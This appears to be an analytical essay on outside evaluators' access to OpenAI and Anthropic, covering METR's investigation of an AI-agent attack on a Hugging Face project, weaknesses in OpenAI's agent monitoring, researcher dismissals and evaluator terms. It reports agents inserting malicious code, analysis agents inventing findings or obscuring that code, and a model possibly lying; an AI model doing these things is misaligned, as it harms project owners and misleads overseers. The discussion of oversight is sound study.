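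The analysis was the weakest part. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the team delegated most of the reading to AI agents, which wrote well over a thousand pages. The team checked what it could but had to defer substantially to the agents. One agent missed a large amount of data when making a draft chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. A third described an attempt to slip malicious code into a private Hugging Face project but did not make clear that it was malicious.

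These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, which accounted for about 5% of the attacking agents. METR couldn't rule out that Sol had lied in its analysis. Mother Jones quotes Greenblatt's later complaint that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, and calls the result "not exactly a complete study". These criticisms are fair, but METR had described the problems at length itself, and three people couldn't have read the material in six days. An evaluator with no ties to OpenAI would have faced the same difficulty. Repeating part of the analysis with another company's model would have been a useful check, but OpenAI might not have let a competitor's model process its confidential transcripts.

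OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the broad scope and terms of the work. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning. METR's private report to the company had over 100, so METR paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also commented on the draft's emphasis and tone, and METR made changes in response. METR admits that worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators after future incidents affected some of its judgment calls in drafting. It stands by its substantive claims, but readers can reasonably trust the report's counts more than its tone.

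Another team, made up of one researcher from METR and one from Redwood, worked at OpenAI under tighter terms from 21 July to 11 August. They tested the company's system for monitoring its own agents and found several weaknesses, which OpenAI says it has fixed. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings, while the public got a broad summary in October. The evaluators hadn't verified the fixes, and they couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, so readers of the summary can't tell how much is missing.

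### The September pledges

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers bring outside evaluators into their companies, and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day that his company would too. According to Boise State Public Radio, he said the evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems.

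That promise is more precise than "deep access", because outsiders can compare what an evaluator can see with what an employee sees. A typical researcher can presumably read the company's internal chat, question colleagues without asking permission and look through documents that nobody selected in advance. But the phrase covers only access. Employees normally can't publish what they learn at work, so an evaluator could have the same access as an employee and still be unable to tell the public about a serious fault.

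### Three dismissals

OpenAI confirmed on 1 October that it had dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), the company said its investigation had found that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". All three worked on safety, and two had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

A week later, the fired researchers gave a different account. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at OpenAI. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that the company had told him verbally that he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, but had not said what he had disclosed or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor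 its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups and had implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denies. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) adds that he called the dismissals "pretextual" and invited the company to put any specific concerns in writing.

OpenAI replied on 9 October with a statement that Financial Express published in full in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said it had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the three described in their letter to its safety committees. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and said it forgave mistakes made in good faith. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

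Outsiders can't tell who is right. Korbak may have been doing his job and still have shared something he wasn't allowed to. OpenAI would probably have issued much the same statement whether it had discovered a leak or wanted a pretext, and the three would probably have denied a leak whether or not there was one, so neither statement is strong evidence. OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by showing a neutral person the disclosures it objected to, but it said that a back and forth wouldn't be productive.

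The dismissals could weaken outside evaluation even if OpenAI was right. If 20 employees know about a serious fault and each has a 10% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator, the evaluator has an 88% chance of hearing about it. If fear of dismissal cuts each employee's chance to 2%, the evaluator's chance falls to 33%. Clear written rules about what employees may tell evaluators would reduce that fear among honest employees.

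Korbak and Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI still included METR among the four organisations it chose in November, but gave it a narrower task than METR had proposed.

### METR moves into Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR employees access to its systems, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported. The six received company hardware, office space and tools roughly comparable to those its own risk assessment teams use. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. The METR employees have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture.

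METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR can say publicly what kind of material it had to remove and whether it thinks the removal was justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station inspectors permanently in the largest banks. The comparison overstates METR's independence, because bank inspectors work for a public authority and a bank can't remove them, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

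These terms followed a dispute. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR published its own proposals, including private interviews with staff and openness about redactions. Public pressure may have helped secure the terms, but Anthropic might already have conceded by then.

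Other evaluators at Anthropic get less. The company is developing three levels of access:

- At the lowest level, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- At the middle level, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public.
- At the highest level, where METR is alone so far, they have access close to an employee's and similar publication rights.

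SecureBio is at the lowest level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights afterwards. SecureBio therefore has a reason to write a review Anthropic likes, and Anthropic can block one it dislikes. SecureBio did reveal that OpenAI had cut its testing time, so it may well be willing to annoy a developer. Still, a favourable review is weaker evidence if Anthropic had to approve it.

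According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic requires its evaluators to be independent of it, so they cannot, for example, own its shares or receive its funding. Faculty, another of its evaluators, belongs to Accenture, which promotes Anthropic's tools to corporate customers. The requirement is fairly narrow if it allows that relationship.

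METR had criticised Anthropic before it began working inside the company. In May, METR (2026) published a review of what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated AI research, and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, which METR considered weak evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, questions and framing. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have published this review. It also counts in Anthropic's favour that it gave METR much deeper access five months later.

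Since the September pledge, METR has published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. The misalignment review came out on 20 October, only five days after Anthropic announced the new access, so METR had probably done much of the work under earlier terms. The automated research review followed on 5 November. METR's findings about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development alarmed people in the field, and some called for new regulation. Anthropic would hardly welcome regulation, but rapid progress also impresses customers and investors, so METR's May criticism is clearer evidence of its independence.

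### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to ITPro, OpenAI said the assessors would receive "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, including source code and training data. The table compares the terms, based on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo's announcement as relayed by Mowshowitz and the press, and OpenAI's descriptions of the work by METR and Goodfire. A dash means these sources are unclear about that term.

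| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months, with a team of six | — | — | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, its monitoring | OpenAI's own tests of alignment |
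| Access | Selected models, some unreleased; some source code, training data and test results | Internal models, using Goodfire's platform | Saved versions of the model from that run, records of its behaviour and monitoring records | A handful of models with their raw reasoning; selected tests; many transcripts |
| Payment | — | — | None, under METR's general policy | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
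| Approval of staff | — | — | — | OpenAI must approve them |
| Talks with employees | Pre-approved people; for others, Apollo must involve OpenAI first | — | — | Pre-approved researchers, according to Mother Jones |
| Redaction | Confidential information, including evidence | — | — | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Editorial control | Publishes two reports with its own conclusions; limits on using what employees say | Mainly informs OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings | — | Keeps it, but can't publish results on internal-only models |
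| Escalation | — | — | — | OpenAI's contact, then executives and a board committee; can also go to the committee directly |

The word "agreements" overstates how settled METR's part was. OpenAI wrote that it "intended" to conduct two assessments with METR and had only preliminarily agreed to the one on monitoring. The other concerns a single run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within that run, but this freedom doesn't extend to other runs, even if METR suspects that a problem started in one of them.

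Apollo had more influence over its questions than METR had in July. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) links to a post of 1 October in which Apollo set out four claims that every safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, should make about scheming, and asked for "persistent, deep access" to verify them. The November plan also has four claims. Apollo will assess whether training encouraged models to subvert their developer's intentions, whether demanding tests bring such behaviour out, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. However, Apollo will have only selected material for four months, which falls short of the persistent access it requested.

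Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can publish results only about released models. This restriction is serious because about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were instances of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. METR could tell the public about that model in August, but Transluce's terms wouldn't allow it to publish similar results. Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them, but the public would have to rely on the committee to do so.

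### Can OpenAI suppress an unfavourable finding?

The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* reports that, under their agreement, OpenAI can limit what Apollo sees and can later ask it to remove confidential data and some of its evidence, but not a conclusion just because it looks bad for the company. Apollo likewise says that OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mother Jones wrote that OpenAI can "withhold information" for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property. This refers to the limits on what Apollo sees, although such press accounts can be read as saying that OpenAI may hold back findings it dislikes.

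OpenAI has no general right to suppress Apollo's unfavorable findings, but it could still weaken them considerably. Suppose Apollo found that a model hid its mistakes in 12 of 40 runs, and OpenAI considered the figures confidential. Apollo might then have to write that the model "sometimes" hid its mistakes. That would be accurate, but readers couldn't tell whether the problem was rare or common. OpenAI could also keep Apollo from finding the problem at all by refusing access to the records that would reveal it.

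Information from employees is even harder to publish. Apollo can use what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an employee mentioned that a monitor had been off for two weeks. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and withheld the monitor's logs for security reasons, Apollo couldn't report the failure. It could say that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule is reasonable because employees can be mistaken and publishing a rumour could be unfair to the company, but it also lets OpenAI keep a true statement out of the report by withholding both confirmation and evidence.

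### What evaluators can say about the limits of their access

A right to publish these limits is valuable because a reassuring result means little if the developer chose which evidence to provide. Suppose evidence of a serious fault is in one of ten sets of records, and the developer provides seven. If it picks the seven without regard to the fault, the evaluator has a 70% chance of receiving the right set. If it knows where the evidence is and withholds it, the chance is zero. In both cases, the evaluator might honestly report finding no serious fault.

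Transluce has the clearest published right of this kind at OpenAI. It can ask for more access during its work, and has promised to report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Readers in the example would learn that three sets were missing, though not what they contained. Apollo will list questions that it couldn't assess and can explain how redactions affect its findings. METR can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions, including by saying that a particular one was unreasonable. In the summer pilot on monitoring, the evaluators couldn't disclose redactions on their own.

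A developer also has more reason to grant a request if the evaluator can publish that it was refused. Some records are too dangerous or too valuable to share, so not every refusal means the developer is hiding something bad. But a developer that refuses many requests, or doesn't explain its refusals, would look worse than one that refuses a few and explains why. This only works if evaluators ask for material they expect the developer to refuse. An evaluator that doesn't want to seem difficult may not ask, and then it will have no refusal to report.

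### Do the terms meet AEF-1?

If Transluce starts on 7 December, its six weeks will include 28 working days, excluding Christmas Day and New Year's Day. That should meet AEF-1's figure of 20 days unless the office closes for more than those two holidays. Apollo's four months are well above that figure. METR's six days on the Hugging Face investigation were far below it, and OpenAI had originally planned only two.

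Transluce and METR take no fee, which eases concerns about financial control. It is hard to judge the financial independence of Apollo and Goodfire without knowing whether OpenAI pays them or how much. OpenAI's power to approve Transluce's staff could also be a problem. Transluce says OpenAI can screen people for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible criteria, but OpenAI could also use a vague confidentiality concern to exclude a known critic. Transluce could limit this risk by reporting how many people OpenAI rejected.

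Transluce has promised to document its conditions using AEF-1 in its final report. Its terms seem likely to pass, partly because AEF-1 often allows restrictions that evaluators disclose. The forum's September letter on embedded evaluators is stricter and calls for full editorial control. An evaluator that can't publish anything about internal-only models lacks that control, even if it writes every word of its report. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, so it accepted less than its own group had called for two months earlier. It may have preferred seeing such a model under a publication ban to not seeing it at all.

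Neither document deals well with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but haven't finalised the details. Transluce will therefore be writing its report on the pilot around the time it negotiates with OpenAI for that access. Signing both agreements together would have been safer, because OpenAI then couldn't reduce the 2027 access because it disliked the first report.

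### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

By its own account, Transluce doesn't have the access Altman promised. It said in its announcement that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. This is strong evidence, because Transluce had no obvious reason to understate the access it had just negotiated. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October.

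Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale objects most to the limits on talking to people. She argues that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots, and she mocks the idea of an "employee" who has no Slack access and may discuss company information only with approved colleagues. Under Apollo's agreement, if someone who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. After the October dismissals, few employees with a safety concern would want to go ahead on those terms.

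Mother Jones also objects that OpenAI gave each assessor different terms and different amounts of time. Some variation is reasonable, because a review of test methods needs different material from a search through training records. But separate deals also allow a developer to give the least access to the evaluator it fears most, and readers can't easily tell which reason explains a difference in access. Mother Jones discloses a conflict of interest, which is that its parent company has sued OpenAI over copyright. Its account of the terms largely agrees with what the assessors have published, so the lawsuit is a reason to discount its tone more than its facts.

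Mowshowitz is less hostile. He thinks OpenAI chose credible partners for valuable work that nobody had forced it to do, but concludes that the agreements don't meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented them as support for its commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention the pledge of 12 September. The Accord requires only an independent outside assessment, which is much easier to satisfy. He hopes the pilots will lead to something closer to the original promise. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

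OpenAI told NPR, in a story carried by Boise State Public Radio, that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and help establish good practice. It added that assessors can seek official statements about things they learn informally. No official standard exists, but the forum had published its minimum conditions two months earlier, METR had published proposals in October, and Anthropic had already given outsiders much wider access. The lack of a standard might explain why OpenAI started cautiously, but Altman had set one himself by promising access like an employee's.

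OpenAI may still widen the access. Transluce's pilot should run until about mid-January 2027. Apollo hadn't announced a start date when it described its project, so its four months will end in mid-March at the earliest. It could publish the first of its two reports before then.
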